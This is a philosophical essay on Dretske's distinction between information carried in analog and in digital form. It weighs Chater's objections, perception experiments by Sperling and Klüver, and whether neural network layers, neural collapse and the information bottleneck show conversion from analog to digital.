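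A signal, together with the background facts, rules out some of the rows. Let R be the statement that the truth lies in one of the remaining rows. R follows from the signal. Any other relevant statement that follows from the signal is true in all the remaining rows, so it follows from R. R can't have been certain already, because then everything that follows from it would have been certain too, and the signal would have carried nothing relevant. The signal therefore carries R in digital form. If Bill's reply counts only as a yes, two rows remain, coffee with poison and coffee without, so R is the statement that there is coffee. If it counts as a faltering yes, one row remains, and R is the statement that there is poisoned coffee.

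The proof also works for an unlimited number of relevant statements, provided that a finite list of statements can express the signal and the background facts.

It follows that nearly every process converts some information from analog to digital form. If a process's output depends only on its input and carries any relevant information, it carries some information in digital form. The input carried that information too, and if it also carried anything more specific, it carried that information in analog form, so the process has converted it. Even a cheap tape recorder does this, since its recording carries in digital form whatever information the hiss doesn't obscure. Some very simple objects carry information in digital form without any process. The fact that a magnet's north pole is at one end carries in digital form the information that its south pole is at the other.

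Chater concluded that we should speak of conversion only for a particular piece of information. A tape recorder converts some information, but not the information that the speaker is angry. Dretske could accept this, since he required cognition to convert information into "appropriate" digital form. His account then depends heavily on what counts as appropriate. Perhaps it is information about things like tigers and smugglers, which no simple instrument can register, unlike information about temperature or magnetism. But even if we could draw that line, we could still redescribe the input so that no conversion occurs.

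Suppose a light sensor has 100,000 points, each either lit or dark, so it has 2^100,000 possible states. It is connected to a detector that fires when there is a ferret in view. When there is one, the sensor's state typically carries that information in analog form, because it also carries more specific information about the scene. Suppose the detector's firing carries the information in digital form, so that it carries nothing more specific about the scene than that there is a ferret. Now put all the sensor states that make the detector fire into one group, and describe the sensor only as being in that group or not. If the detector fires, the sensor must be in the group, so the firing carries all the information that being in the group carries. Being in the group therefore can't carry anything more specific than the presence of a ferret, or the firing would carry it too. So on this description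 the sensor already carries the information in digital form, and the detector doesn't convert it from analog to digital.

The gear device for learner drivers illustrates this with numbers. If we describe the speedometer by its exact reading, 6.64 bits go into the converter and an average of 1.74 come out. If we describe it only by which of the four ranges the pointer is in, 1.74 bits go in and 1.74 come out, although the device is the same. We can treat an image classifier in the same way. If we describe a photograph only as one that the classifier labels "dog", it already carries exactly the information that the label carries, before the first layer has processed it.

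These are strange descriptions of a sensor or a photograph, and Chater calls such idealisations "just crazy". But he thinks a theory of information can't rule them out, any more than arithmetic can settle what to count. A book is one thing, or 315 things if we count its 314 pages and its cover. Once we decide what counts as a thing, there is a right answer to how many there are. Dretske makes a very similar comparison in discussing channel conditions. He says that no refrigerator is ever empty if dust and molecules count as things. The two seem closer on this point than Chater's criticism suggests.

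### Ways of choosing a description

Dretske had already accepted a good deal of relativity. He used k to make the information a signal carries depend on what the receiver knows. Chater considers k unnecessary, because receivers who know different things require different idealisations of the same situation. Dretske also granted that pragmatic considerations partly determine which conditions count as fixed. He did not see this as an objection, because he thought our ordinary talk of knowledge was pragmatic in the same way.

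But fixed conditions rule out some possibilities without settling how finely to divide the rest, and in Bill's case the choice between digital and analog depends on that division. Dretske came closer to this issue when he called the speedometer analog relative to the information the gear device is there to communicate. This suggests that something about a system, and not just the interests of whoever is studying it, could determine the right description.

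Laws of nature determine whether one state guarantees another, but not which states to consider. The exact state of the ferret sensor and that state's membership of the group are both lawfully connected with ferrets. If we tried to avoid choosing by including everything that has a lawful effect on the signal, we would also have to include every source of error.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes argues that probabilities of exactly 1 belong to an "idealized world". Dretske had said that an attendant who looks at the pressure gauge on a boiler knows what the pressure is. Suppes replies that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have developed a theory of the errors that remain after they remove every cause of error they can find. If these errors follow a bell-shaped curve, only a range that includes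 every possible pressure has a probability of exactly 1. The complete description, which made an utterance carry too much information, would therefore make the gauge carry almost none.

Suppes would drop the requirement of certainty and accept that information decays as it passes from one signal to the next. But without certainty, a signal may have no most specific piece of information. Chater keeps the requirement by including probabilities in the content. A reading could make it certain that the pressure has an 80% probability of being within a given range. This saves the definition, but one still has to decide to include facts about probabilities among the possible states.

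A more promising approach is to describe a signal by only those properties that cause the effect in question. Dretske imagines a friend who announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If the pattern makes someone indoors believe that the friend has arrived, Dretske says that the information has caused the belief, because the pattern carries the information. The knocks may also frighten a fly, but any knocks of that loudness would have done so, whatever their pattern. Dretske used the example to explain what knowledge is, but one could also use it to choose a description of the signal, which would include the pattern when the effect is the belief and the loudness when the effect is the fly's fright.

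This gives a reason for choosing one description over another, but the reason differs for each effect. It also doesn't clearly exclude the strange description of the ferret sensor. The states that make the detector fire may have no simple physical property in common. Dretske says that the various inputs to a complex system may share only the information they carry, and that we then have to describe the cause in terms of that information. But if we describe the sensor's state simply as one that indicates a ferret, we put it in the same group that made the conversion disappear. To exclude that description, we would have to ask what some particular process can respond to directly, which is roughly the approach Chater took.

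An artefact's design is a good guide to how we should describe it. Chater contrasts a scientist with a clockmaker. If a pendulum swings irregularly, the scientist revises the description of the pendulum, while the clockmaker adjusts the pendulum until it fits the description. We usually think of a burglar alarm as the clockmaker thinks of the pendulum. If it goes off for no reason, we conclude that it needs repair, not that its sound never had anything to do with burglars. Given the alarm's purpose, we should distinguish burglars from no burglars, and ringing from silence, and ignore the pitch of the bell.

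Even so, the inventor, the manufacturer, the shop and the householder may each have a different purpose. Two people can also use the same signal for different purposes. A customs officer who sees the lookout's lamp cares about what is happening on the coast, while the lookout's wife may want to know whether her husband is awake or frightened. The lamp may carry "smugglers are approaching" in digital form relative to the facts that matter to the officer, and in analog form relative to those that matter to the wife. A more serious problem for Dretske is that an alarm's purpose comes from what people believe and want. He was trying to explain belief in terms of information, so using people's purposes to choose the description would make his account circular.

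Dretske therefore needed functions that don't come from anyone's intentions, and he looked for them in the period of learning in which a type of state acquires its content. Chater repeats an objection of Jerry Fodor's. A child who learned about apples from real ones may never have seen a wax apple, but would have responded to one in the same way. The child's state therefore correlated with "apple or wax apple" during the lessons just as reliably as with "apple". Chater adds that if the child would not have recognised a russet, the state correlated more reliably with "apple other than a russet" than with "apple". We can't determine from the learning alone which of these is the content. Other philosophers have appealed to natural selection or to ideal conditions for perception, but Chater finds these proposals too controversial to settle the question.

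Much of Dretske's theory survives even if nothing singles out one description for all purposes. Once we have listed the states of the source and the signal, it is an objective matter whether the signal carries a given piece of information in digital form, as it is for each row of the table about Bill. We can also follow a piece of information through a system and find where it passes from analog to digital form, if we keep the descriptions of the stages fixed. But we can no longer say that pictures are analog and statements digital by nature, or that a process is special simply because it converts information.

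For a neural network, this means that a claim about conversion has to specify how finely we distinguish a layer's activations. Two photographs of dogs may produce lists of activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place. If that difference counts, the layer may carry the information that the network was shown one photograph rather than the other. If we round the activations to three places, the layer may carry only the information that the photograph was one of the two.

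## Whether perception is analog and belief digital

Dretske distinguished analog from digital form mainly to separate perceiving from believing. In his view, perceptual experience, the way things look, sound or feel, carries information in analog form, embedded in more specific detail. A belief extracts one piece of that information and carries it in digital form. Experience and belief therefore code information differently, as do the speedometer and the tone it triggers. Psychologists who described the mind as an information processor tended to treat seeing, recognising and knowing as stages of one continuous process, with some recognition at every stage, which Dretske thought was a confusion.

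### Seeing without knowing

On this view, one can see a daffodil without seeing that it is a daffodil. Dretske imagines a child with keen eyesight learning about flowers from a nearsighted teacher. The child may get more information from the daffodil than the teacher does, so a magnifying glass wouldn't help her. She needs to learn to recode the information she already has, so that she responds to daffodils as one kind of thing. Until she does, the information that the flower is a daffodil is in her experience but not in her beliefs.

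A man who glances at a playground may see all 27 children in it but believe only that there are more than a dozen. Dretske argues that the man's experience must have carried the information that there were exactly 27, since otherwise it wouldn't be true that he saw 27 children and not 26 or 28. But "He saw 27 children" might be true simply because 27 children were in plain view, even if a 28th would have made no difference to how the scene looked to him. In that case, by Dretske's own definition, the man's experience would not carry the information that there were 27.

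Dretske accepted that experience can omit some of the information that reaches the eye. We may see a child at the edge of the visual field, for example, without getting information about the colour of her clothes. He also did not think that experience consists of little pictures in the head. On his account, a sensory state counts as experience only if it supplies information to a system that can convert it to digital form. A camera therefore doesn't see, however much detail it records, and neither does any system that is incapable of knowledge.

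Unlike the gear device, people can change which information they extract, temporarily by shifting attention or more permanently by learning. But they can extract only a limited amount at once. Psychologists had estimated that a person gets about 27 bits of information from a picture. The engineer J. R. Pierce, whom Dretske quotes, pointed out that nobody could transmit a convincing picture in 27 bits, which is only enough to specify a grid of 27 squares, each black or white. Pierce concluded that the psychologists had measured a person's output, not their input. For Dretske, the limit applied to the conversion from analog to digital form, not to experience.

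### Sperling's letters

Dretske relied on experiments in Sperling's *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960) for evidence that people take in more information than they can report. Five observers looked at cards of letters for 50 milliseconds, usually too short for them to move their eyes. When they tried to write down all the letters on a card, they got about 4.3 right on average, however many more it contained. Varying the exposure between 15 and 500 milliseconds made little difference. Yet observers in experiments of this kind had long insisted that they saw more than they could report.

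Sperling tested this by asking observers to report only part of a card. Some cards had twelve letters and digits in three rows of four, and a high, middle or low tone told the observer which row to write down. Since observers couldn't predict which row they would be asked for, the share of that row they got right estimates how much of the whole card was available to them.

| When the tone sounded | Share correct | Symbols available, out of 12 |
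|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the card appeared | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the card disappeared | 76% | 9.1 |
| 1 second after it disappeared | 38% | 4.6 |
| No tone; observers reported the whole card | 36% | 4.3 |

The 9.1 symbols available as the card disappeared amount to 40.6 bits, out of 53.6 on the card. A review a few years earlier had estimated that a person could take in less than 25 bits at a glance. The surplus was gone within about a second. Observers said the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the card disappeared, and Sperling concluded that a fading visual image stored the information.

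Dretske describes the cue as a marker that appeared in different positions, although Sperling used tones. On Dretske's reading, the fading image carries information about all the letters, and the cue changes which pieces of that information the observer converts into digital form.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that information about most of the letters outlasts the card. It gives less support to the claim that the limit lies in conversion. Sperling described the limit as one of memory. Observers may have recognised most of the letters and forgotten many of them before they could write them down, in which case they used the tone to choose which letters to keep. Sperling cites evidence that reading a letter takes about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, an observer could read all twelve symbols in 120 milliseconds, while the image was still legible. Observers also confused letters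 that sound alike, such as B and D, as well as letters that look alike, such as E and F, which suggests that they had already named some of the letters to themselves.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the existence of a brief visual store, called iconic memory. *Visual memory* (2026), a review, says that people at first had access to all the information in the arrays, which goes somewhat beyond Sperling's figure of 9.1 symbols out of 12. *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* (2021) locates the store in monkeys in the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, which fits Dretske's idea of a store that precedes recognition. But the advantage of reporting only part of a display does not appear with every kind of display. *The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* (2024) found no such advantage in three experiments,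 in line with several earlier studies.

Researchers disagree more about whether people experience everything in the store. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block holds that observers consciously experience all the letters but can access only a few for report. Dretske held a similar view. *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* (2022) calls this reading of Sperling's result controversial.

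*“Normal” Hallucinations and Attention* (2021) describes an experiment in which Mack and colleagues tested Block's view with a display of four circles around a group of letters. A tone after each display told participants whether to report the circles or the letters. On the 101st trial, without warning, the display had no letters. The tone told participants to report the circles, but the experimenters then asked for the letters as well, and most participants entered some. Mack and colleagues argued that people who experienced everything in the store would have noticed that the letters were missing. This counts against Block, though not decisively. Some participants may have guessed because they were asked for letters, and the image may have faded by the time they turned from the circles to the letters.

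The dispute matters for Dretske because he identified the rich analog state with experience. If people don't experience most of what is in the sensory store, the store and belief still code information differently, but experience might be nearly as selective as belief.

### Klüver's rectangles

The other main experiment Dretske used was by the psychologist Heinrich Klüver, who reported his work with monkeys in *Behavior mechanisms in monkeys* (1933). Klüver trained monkeys to choose the larger of two rectangles. When he changed the sizes, they still chose the larger one. Psychologists call this transposition. An animal that has learned to choose a 10-centimetre circle over a 5-centimetre one will usually reject the 10-centimetre circle when it appears beside a 20-centimetre one. Kuenne notes in *Experimental investigation of the relation of language to transposition behavior* (1946) that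 Gestalt psychologists, who held that people and animals perceive organised wholes, took such results as conclusive evidence that animals respond to relations.

Dretske argued that the two rectangles must have looked different to the monkeys before they learned to do this, because no system of rewards could teach an animal to choose between things it could not tell apart. So the information that one rectangle was larger was already in their experience, and training taught them to extract it. He allowed that training can sometimes change how things look, but saw no reason to think that it always does.

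He then considered three rectangles, A, B and C, in order of size. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the middle one, but monkeys find this very hard. Even if monkeys couldn't do it at all, they could still see that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, which together guarantee that B is in the middle. Their experience would therefore carry this information in analog form, although they couldn't extract it.

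The first part of the argument shows that information about size reached some state that learning could draw on, but not that this state was a conscious experience. The Gestalt psychologists also overestimated how strongly transposition supports the view that animals extract a relation. Suppose rewards incline an animal to approach circles of about 10 centimetres and avoid those of about 5. If both tendencies spread to neighbouring sizes, a somewhat larger circle might attract the animal more than the 10-centimetre one, even if the animal had never registered which was larger. This explanation is less plausible when animals keep choosing the larger shape over a wide range of sizes, as Dretske says Klüver's monkeys did.

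### Perception also classifies

Chater objected that perception itself converts information from analog to digital form. Vision starts from a pattern of light on the retina and ends with something that memory and reasoning can use, such as a description of a cat on a mat. The information in that description arrived with much more specific information about the light, so the whole process is a clear case of conversion on Dretske's definition.

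The stages within the process also convert information. Theories of vision in the 1980s described a series of representations, from blobs and lines to surfaces and then objects. To register a line, the visual system has to treat many different patterns of light as the same. To register that a surface slants at a certain angle, it has to do the same for surfaces of many colours and textures. Hearing works similarly, from simple features of a sound to who is speaking and what they are saying.

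Chater used the perceptual constancies to answer the possible reply that Dretske meant experience, not the machinery that produces it. In these cases, a thing looks the same although the pattern of light from it changes. A person who walks away doesn't seem to shrink. A ring looks circular from many angles, although its image on the retina is usually an ellipse. The shaded part of a wall looks the same colour as the rest. Dretske had described such cases himself. But if a ring at ten different tilts casts ten different images and looks circular every time, the visual system has treated different inputs as the same, which is what Dretske took classification to be.

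A tilted ring looks tilted as well as circular, so the experience as a whole may still carry the information about its angle. The visual system may have separated the shape from the tilt without discarding either. But whatever registers the shape alone must respond the same way to all ten images. Dretske can therefore still claim that experience as a whole is rich, but not that classification begins only when a belief forms.

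Identifying sensation with the first response of the sense organs doesn't help either. The chemical state of a light receptor in the eye plausibly carries no information about the scene beyond the local intensity of certain wavelengths, so it carries that intensity in digital form. Chater proved that almost any process that carries information converts some of it from analog to digital form.

The best defence of Dretske is to apply the distinction to one piece of information at a time, as Chater himself recommended. Suppose John is losing a game of chess. The light reaching an observer's eye may carry in analog form the information that he is losing, and so may the neural pattern the retina produces in response. The retina has converted some information about brightness to digital form, but not the information that John is losing. The observer has a state that carries that information in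 digital form only after much more processing. Similarly, an experience of the playground can carry in analog form the information that there are more than a dozen children, no matter how many lines and surfaces the visual system has already classified.

This defence preserves the examples of the daffodil and the children, but it no longer gives a single border between perception and thought. Very early, the visual system may extract the information that there is an edge, then somewhat later that a ring is circular, and finally that John is losing. Dretske could accept that the visual system digitalises edges without forming beliefs about them, since he also required that a belief help control what the system does. But then the difference in coding doesn't separate belief from perception without this further requirement.

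The defence also assumes that each stage has a fixed description. If Chater's strange description of the ferret sensor were applied to the retina, the eye rather than the detector would do all the converting, so by Dretske's test only the eye would be cognitive.

### Other accounts of analog representation

Other philosophers have tried to explain what makes a representation analog by looking at how the representing state is related to what it represents. Their accounts don't depend on whether the representation carries anything more specific than a given fact. Two of these accounts also depart from the engineers' view that analog means continuous.

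Maley (2021), in *The physicality of representation*, defends an account that he developed from a suggestion by the philosopher David Lewis. On this account, a representation is analog if it represents one quantity by a physical quantity that rises and falls with it. For example, a column of mercury 55 millimetres high represents a higher temperature than one of 54 millimetres. The numeral "55", by contrast, is no bigger than "54" and represents a number by its digits, which is what Maley means by digital. Neither kind is continuous or discrete by definition. An hourglass that dropped one grain every second would still be analog, because more sand at the bottom would mean that more time had passed. Some representations, such as the word "desk", are neither analog nor digital.

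Kulvicki (2014), in *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle*, starts from what people can do with a representation. Someone looking at a mercury thermometer can read off the exact temperature, or only that it is between 70 and 75 degrees, or that it is warm enough to swim. A rough reading of the mercury's height gives a rough reading of the temperature. Kulvicki calls a representation analog if it shares enough structure with what it represents to support this open-ended search, from precise details to general facts. A thermometer that moves in steps of one degree still counts as analog, and so does a digital photograph.

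A thermometer whose column has only two heights, short below freezing and tall otherwise, doesn't qualify as analog, because there is almost nothing to search for. Kulvicki notes that it would still be analog on Maley's account, since the taller column means a higher temperature. He also imagines a thermometer on which someone has cut the temperature scale into a thousand small ranges and reassigned them at random to parts of the column. Each exact height still stands for one temperature, but the user now learns almost nothing about the temperature from a rough reading of the height.

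Dretske's account classifies these cases differently from the other two. The table compares the three accounts on whether each representation is analog. Dretske's classification depends on which piece of information is chosen, and here it is that the temperature is not below freezing. Each representation is accurate, and the temperature is at or above freezing.

| Representation | Dretske: form of "not below freezing" | Lewis and Maley | Kulvicki |
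|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mercury thermometer | Analog | Analog | Analog |
| Thermometer with two heights | Digital | Analog | Not analog |
| Thermometer with a scrambled scale | Analog | Not analog | Not analog |
| The words "the freezing point of water" | Analog | Not analog | Not analog |

The words in the last row name an exact temperature. For someone who trusts them as a report, they carry the information that it is exactly that temperature and also the less specific information that it is not below freezing. But no part or feature of the phrase stands for the whole range of temperatures that are not below freezing, so Kulvicki denies that the phrase represents that range.

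The scrambled thermometer shows a weakness in Dretske's use of his distinction. It carries the same amount of information as an ordinary one, and carries "not below freezing" in analog form, but a user would need the whole list of reassigned ranges to extract that information. Dretske's buzzer, which sounds only when the scene exactly matches a certain picture, also carries information in analog form that is hard to extract. If the child's experience of daffodils were like a set of such buzzers, one for every possible view, it could carry all the right information and still not help her with a view she hadn't seen before. Dretske's definition doesn't distinguish such an experience from ordinary sight, but Kulvicki's does.

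Kulvicki also thinks his account helps explain what is distinctive about perception. Several philosophers and psychologists had observed that if one cuts up a picture of a person, each piece is a picture of part of the person. Kulvicki extends this observation beyond physical pieces. If we ignore the colours in a photograph and attend only to light and dark, what remains still represents the scene, in less detail. If perceptual states work like this, Dretske was right to call them analog, but because of their structure and not just the amount of information they carry.

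The conference paper *Analog and Digital Representation Reconsidered* (2026) rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that all perception has one format and all thought another. One of its examples is the experience of seeing one billiard ball make another move. The experience is immediate and, like much perception, persists even when people know it is an illusion, but training and background expectations also affect it. The paper proposes that formats belong to parts of a network. A node or group of nodes is analog if its level of activity tracks some quantity. A larger structure is digital if the way its parts are organised determines what combinations of separate tokens mean. Interface nodes translate between the two. This fits Chater's point that conversion happens throughout perception, but it makes the border between perception and thought depend on how particular parts connect.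 Applying the proposal would require finding out what each part tracks and how later parts read it.

### The activations of a neural network

The activations of an artificial network seem to vary continuously, as an analog signal does, but the computer stores them digitally. An activation stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so it varies in steps, though usually very small ones. The accounts disagree about whether these steps matter.

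For Maley, whether a representation is analog or digital depends on its physical medium. In one of his examples, four wires represent the number seven in binary, as 0111, with one wire at zero volts and the other three at five. Eight would be 1000, with only one wire at five volts. The total voltage falls when the number rises from seven to eight, so no physical quantity grows with the number. A network activation stored this way is digital. If a different machine ran the same network and represented each activation by a single voltage that rose with it, the activations would be analog.

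On Kulvicki's account, activations can be analog even when they are stored digitally, just as a digital photograph can. They are analog if a rough version of them gives whatever uses them a rough version of what they represent. A layer is analog in this sense if rounding its activations blurs the details of a photograph but still lets the next layer respond to the photograph's general layout. It isn't analog if a slight change in the activations turns the representation of a dog into that of a teapot. A final output of only "dog" or "no dog" leaves almost nothing to search, like the thermometer with two heights.

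The 2026 conference paper would allow a single network to have both analog and digital parts. A unit whose activation rises with the brightness of a patch would be analog, while a group of units that represents a word only through a particular combination of on and off states would be digital.

For Dretske, a signal carries a piece of information in analog form if it also carries more specific information about the same thing, and in digital form if it doesn't, however its values are stored and whether or not they vary smoothly. Suppose a unit responds only to pictures of dogs, and its activation is 0.83 for a dog seen from the side and 0.41 for one seen from the front. If these values guarantee the viewpoint, the unit carries in analog form the information that the picture shows a dog. If a later unit outputs 1 for every picture of a dog and for nothing else, it carries that information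 in digital form, even though the same computer stores both units' values in the same way.

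## The case that layered networks convert information from analog to digital form

A classifier that reliably labels pictures of many different dogs as "dog" has converted information from analog to digital form somewhere between its input and output. A stronger claim is that this conversion happens repeatedly, with successive layers each doing part of it.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to calculate by hand can work in this way. It receives two whole numbers, x1 and x2, each from 0 to 3, and has to output whether x1 is larger. If all 16 pairs are equally likely, each pair carries 4 bits. Between the input and the output is a hidden layer of two units:

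h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

The output is 1 if h1 − h2 is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If x1 is 3 and x2 is 1, the hidden activations are 2 and 0. They would also be 2 and 0 if x1 were 2 and x2 were 0, so the hidden layer carries only the difference between the numbers and which is larger. The output is the same for all six pairs in which x1 is larger.

| Stage | State when x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 | Pairs that produce this state | Bits this state carries | Average bits over all pairs |
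|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden layer | 2, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.66 |
| Output | 1 | 6 | 1.42 | 0.95 |

The averages come from counting pairs. The difference x1 − x2 takes seven values, from −3 to 3, which arise from 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pairs respectively. The output is 1 for 6 pairs and 0 for the other 10.

The hidden layer carries in analog form the information that x1 is larger, because it also carries the more specific information that x1 is larger by exactly 2. The output carries that same information in digital form, because it carries nothing more specific about the pair. The hidden layer has already made one conversion, since it received the information that x1 is larger by 2 nested in the information that the numbers were 3 and 1, and carries it in digital form. This network loses information in two steps, while the device for learner drivers did so in one.

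Another network gives the same outputs without losing any information in its hidden layer. Let the hidden units be max(0, x1) and max(0, x2). Since the inputs are never negative, these units copy them, and the same output rule still works. The averages are now 4, 4 and 0.95 bits, so all the loss occurs at the last step. Because the two networks can't be distinguished by their outputs, we have to examine a trained network's hidden layers to find out whether they convert information from analog to digital form.

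### Transformational abstraction

Some image networks contain operations that seem designed to merge different inputs. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that these operations solve an old problem about general ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Buckner thinks Locke had seen a real difficulty in explaining how we come to recognise triangles in general when we only meet particular ones, whose features are incompatible with one another.

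Chairs pose the same problem for a computer, because a chair looks very different from the front than from above. Computer vision researchers call size, position and rotation "nuisance variables" because these change the image of an object but not what kind of object it is.

Buckner's answer concerns deep convolutional networks, which repeat three operations over many layers. The first is filtering, in which the network places a small grid of weights, called a filter, over each patch of the image and computes a weighted sum. With suitable weights, the sum is high where the patch contains a vertical edge, for example, and low elsewhere. The second, rectification, replaces sums below a threshold with zero, so that only clear matches remain. The third is pooling, most commonly max-pooling, in which a unit takes a filter's outputs at several neighbouring positions and passes on only the highest.

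Suppose a filter for vertical edges gives 0, 0.9, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. If the edge moves two places along, the outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 0.9. The pooling unit passes on 0.9 in both cases, so its output doesn't depend on which of the four positions the edge is in. If a pooling unit also takes input from filters for edges of other lengths and angles, its output is less sensitive to changes in size and pose too. The next layer of filters can then detect arrangements of edges, such as corners, without a separate filter for every way each edge might appear. Further layers combine corners into shapes and shapes into objects.

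This design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1979. Fukushima modelled it on two types of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. One type responded to an edge in a particular place, and the other to the same edge over a range of places.

Buckner calls the whole process transformational abstraction, and he treats abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given set of classification tasks, one way of representing things is more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that makes those tasks hard.

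A single pooling unit clearly digitalises information in Dretske's sense, although Buckner, who is concerned with Locke, Berkeley and David Hume, does not argue that networks do this. The information that there is an edge somewhere in a small region arrives nested in information about exactly where it is, and the unit's output no longer carries the exact position. Running such networks backwards to generate pictures confirms the loss, because engineers have to fill in the missing details using assumptions, for example that neighbouring pixels usually have similar contrast.

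A whole layer, though, can be tolerant without losing information. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience in which the images of each category lie on a sheet of paper, and all the sheets are crumpled together into a ball. The layers unfold the sheets until a simple boundary can separate them, and unfolding a sheet destroys nothing on it. Buckner also cites a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that information about nuisance variables was most accessible in the deepest layers of the networks they analysed. Perhaps a network can represent where a chair is more easily once it has represented the chair. Transformational abstraction therefore fits both two-input networks, the one that discards information as it goes and the one that keeps everything until the end.

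The networks also remain sensitive to some irrelevant differences. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but which networks mislabel with high confidence. In these cases, a difference that has nothing to do with the category has passed through every layer and changed the answer.

### Neural collapse

Measurements of trained networks give the conversion view more support, at least for the last layer before the output. Training usually continues long after a network has learned to label its training pictures correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how the last-layer activations change during this late stage. They trained 480 classifiers using three common designs and seven collections of pictures, from handwritten digits to the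 large photograph set ImageNet. Most of the 480 differed only in the size of each adjustment to the weights, and they kept the most accurate network for each of the 21 combinations of design and collection.

For each class of picture, they averaged the activations that its training pictures produced. They then compared how far the activations spread around their own class mean with how far the class means spread around the overall mean. The first spread became negligible relative to the second, and the decline continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures. All the training pictures of one class came to produce nearly the same list of activations.

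The class means also moved towards a symmetrical arrangement, in which they are equally far from the centre and separated by the largest equal angles possible. With three classes, each pair of means would be 120 degrees apart. Increasingly, the networks simply assigned each picture to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named the whole pattern neural collapse. Accuracy on new pictures improved during the late stage in 18 of the 21 cases, although the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points.

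If the collapse were complete, every training picture of a dog would produce identical activations in the last layer. The layer would carry the information that the picture belonged to the class "dog" and nothing about the breed, the pose or the lawn, so it would carry that information in digital form before the network computed any scores. The conversion would then happen inside the network, as the strong claim requires, rather than only in the final choice of a label.

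However, the variation within a class approaches zero without reaching it, and on Dretske's definition a tiny difference can carry as much information as a large one if it depends reliably on the picture. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the remaining differences do. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five mismatched pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a network on the five merged labels until its last-layer activations had collapsed into five clusters.

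Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. A clustering program could separate them given only the activations and the fact that each cluster contained two groups. Yang and colleagues used these groups as labels to train a linear probe, then matched the unnamed groups to the ten classes in whichever way worked best. The probe sorted new pictures into the original classes with 93% accuracy, close to that of a network of the same design trained on all ten labels from the start. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

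A network trained only to distinguish "aeroplane or dog" from four other labels still kept aeroplanes and dogs apart. An accuracy of 93% falls short of the certainty Dretske requires, but it shows that the apparent collapse had not erased the distinction. The conversion view also fits poorly with the order in which the classes emerged in the activations, since the ten original classes appeared early in training and the five merged ones only later. The network seems to have separated the natural kinds first and then moved them closer together in pairs, while keeping them distinguishable.

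These pairs were a hard test, though, since aeroplanes and dogs have little in common for a network to extract. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on 20 natural groups of classes, such as aquatic mammals, and it merged the classes more. In plots of the activations, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, though both stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the same classes at random, the classes within each group remained much more distinct. Whether distinctions survive within a group also depends on the network's design. Yang and colleagues found such distinctions in two of the designs they tried, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG, where the collapse may have been more thorough.

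Recognition mostly concerns new things, and it is less clear that new pictures collapse at all. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that collapse occurred on training pictures but not on test pictures. In several settings, more collapse in training went with worse results on new data. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers have found that collapse carries over to new pictures and even to new classes.

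Neural collapse is now well established. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as a structured and often beneficial pattern in classifiers, and mentions continuing work on the conditions that produce it. Neural collapse shows that a classifier's last layer brings members of a class together, but not that the layer has lost the information that distinguishes them.

### The information bottleneck

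Neural collapse concerns only one layer. A more ambitious theory, which covers all of them, comes from the information bottleneck, a method that the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and colleagues described in 1999. The method looks for a compressed version T of an input X that still carries information about some target Y. It does this by minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

Here I(X;T) is the mutual information between X and T, the average number of bits that T carries about X. The number β sets the weight given to each bit about the target, Y. In the device for learner drivers, X is the speed, Y is the right gear and T is the tone, which carries all the information about the gear but only part of the information about the speed. Dretske's account of classification requires a process that loses detail but keeps the relevant information, and the formula measures both.

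Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the successive layers of a network compress the input in this way. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tried to observe this compression. Their networks had to sort the 4,096 possible 12-digit patterns of ones and zeros into two classes. The correct class depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so a layer could discard all the differences within a group without losing anything relevant. The hidden units used the function tanh, which turns any number into a value between −1 and 1 and flattens out towards both ends. To estimate the mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each activation fell into. They repeated the experiment with 50 networks that started from different random weights.

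Training had two phases. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the correct answer. During the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input, and the layers nearest the output lost it fastest. Networks trained on 85% of the patterns kept most of the information about the correct answer, but those trained on only 5% lost much of it in the second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information about the input to random fluctuations in the training steps, and thought it largely explained why networks perform well on new data.

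This would be very close to what Dretske described, a system that learns to recognise things by learning what to discard. But Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the second phase mainly to the combination of tanh and the 30 intervals. When they replaced tanh in the hidden layers with the rectifying function max(0, x) (ReLU), which is more common in practice, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers.

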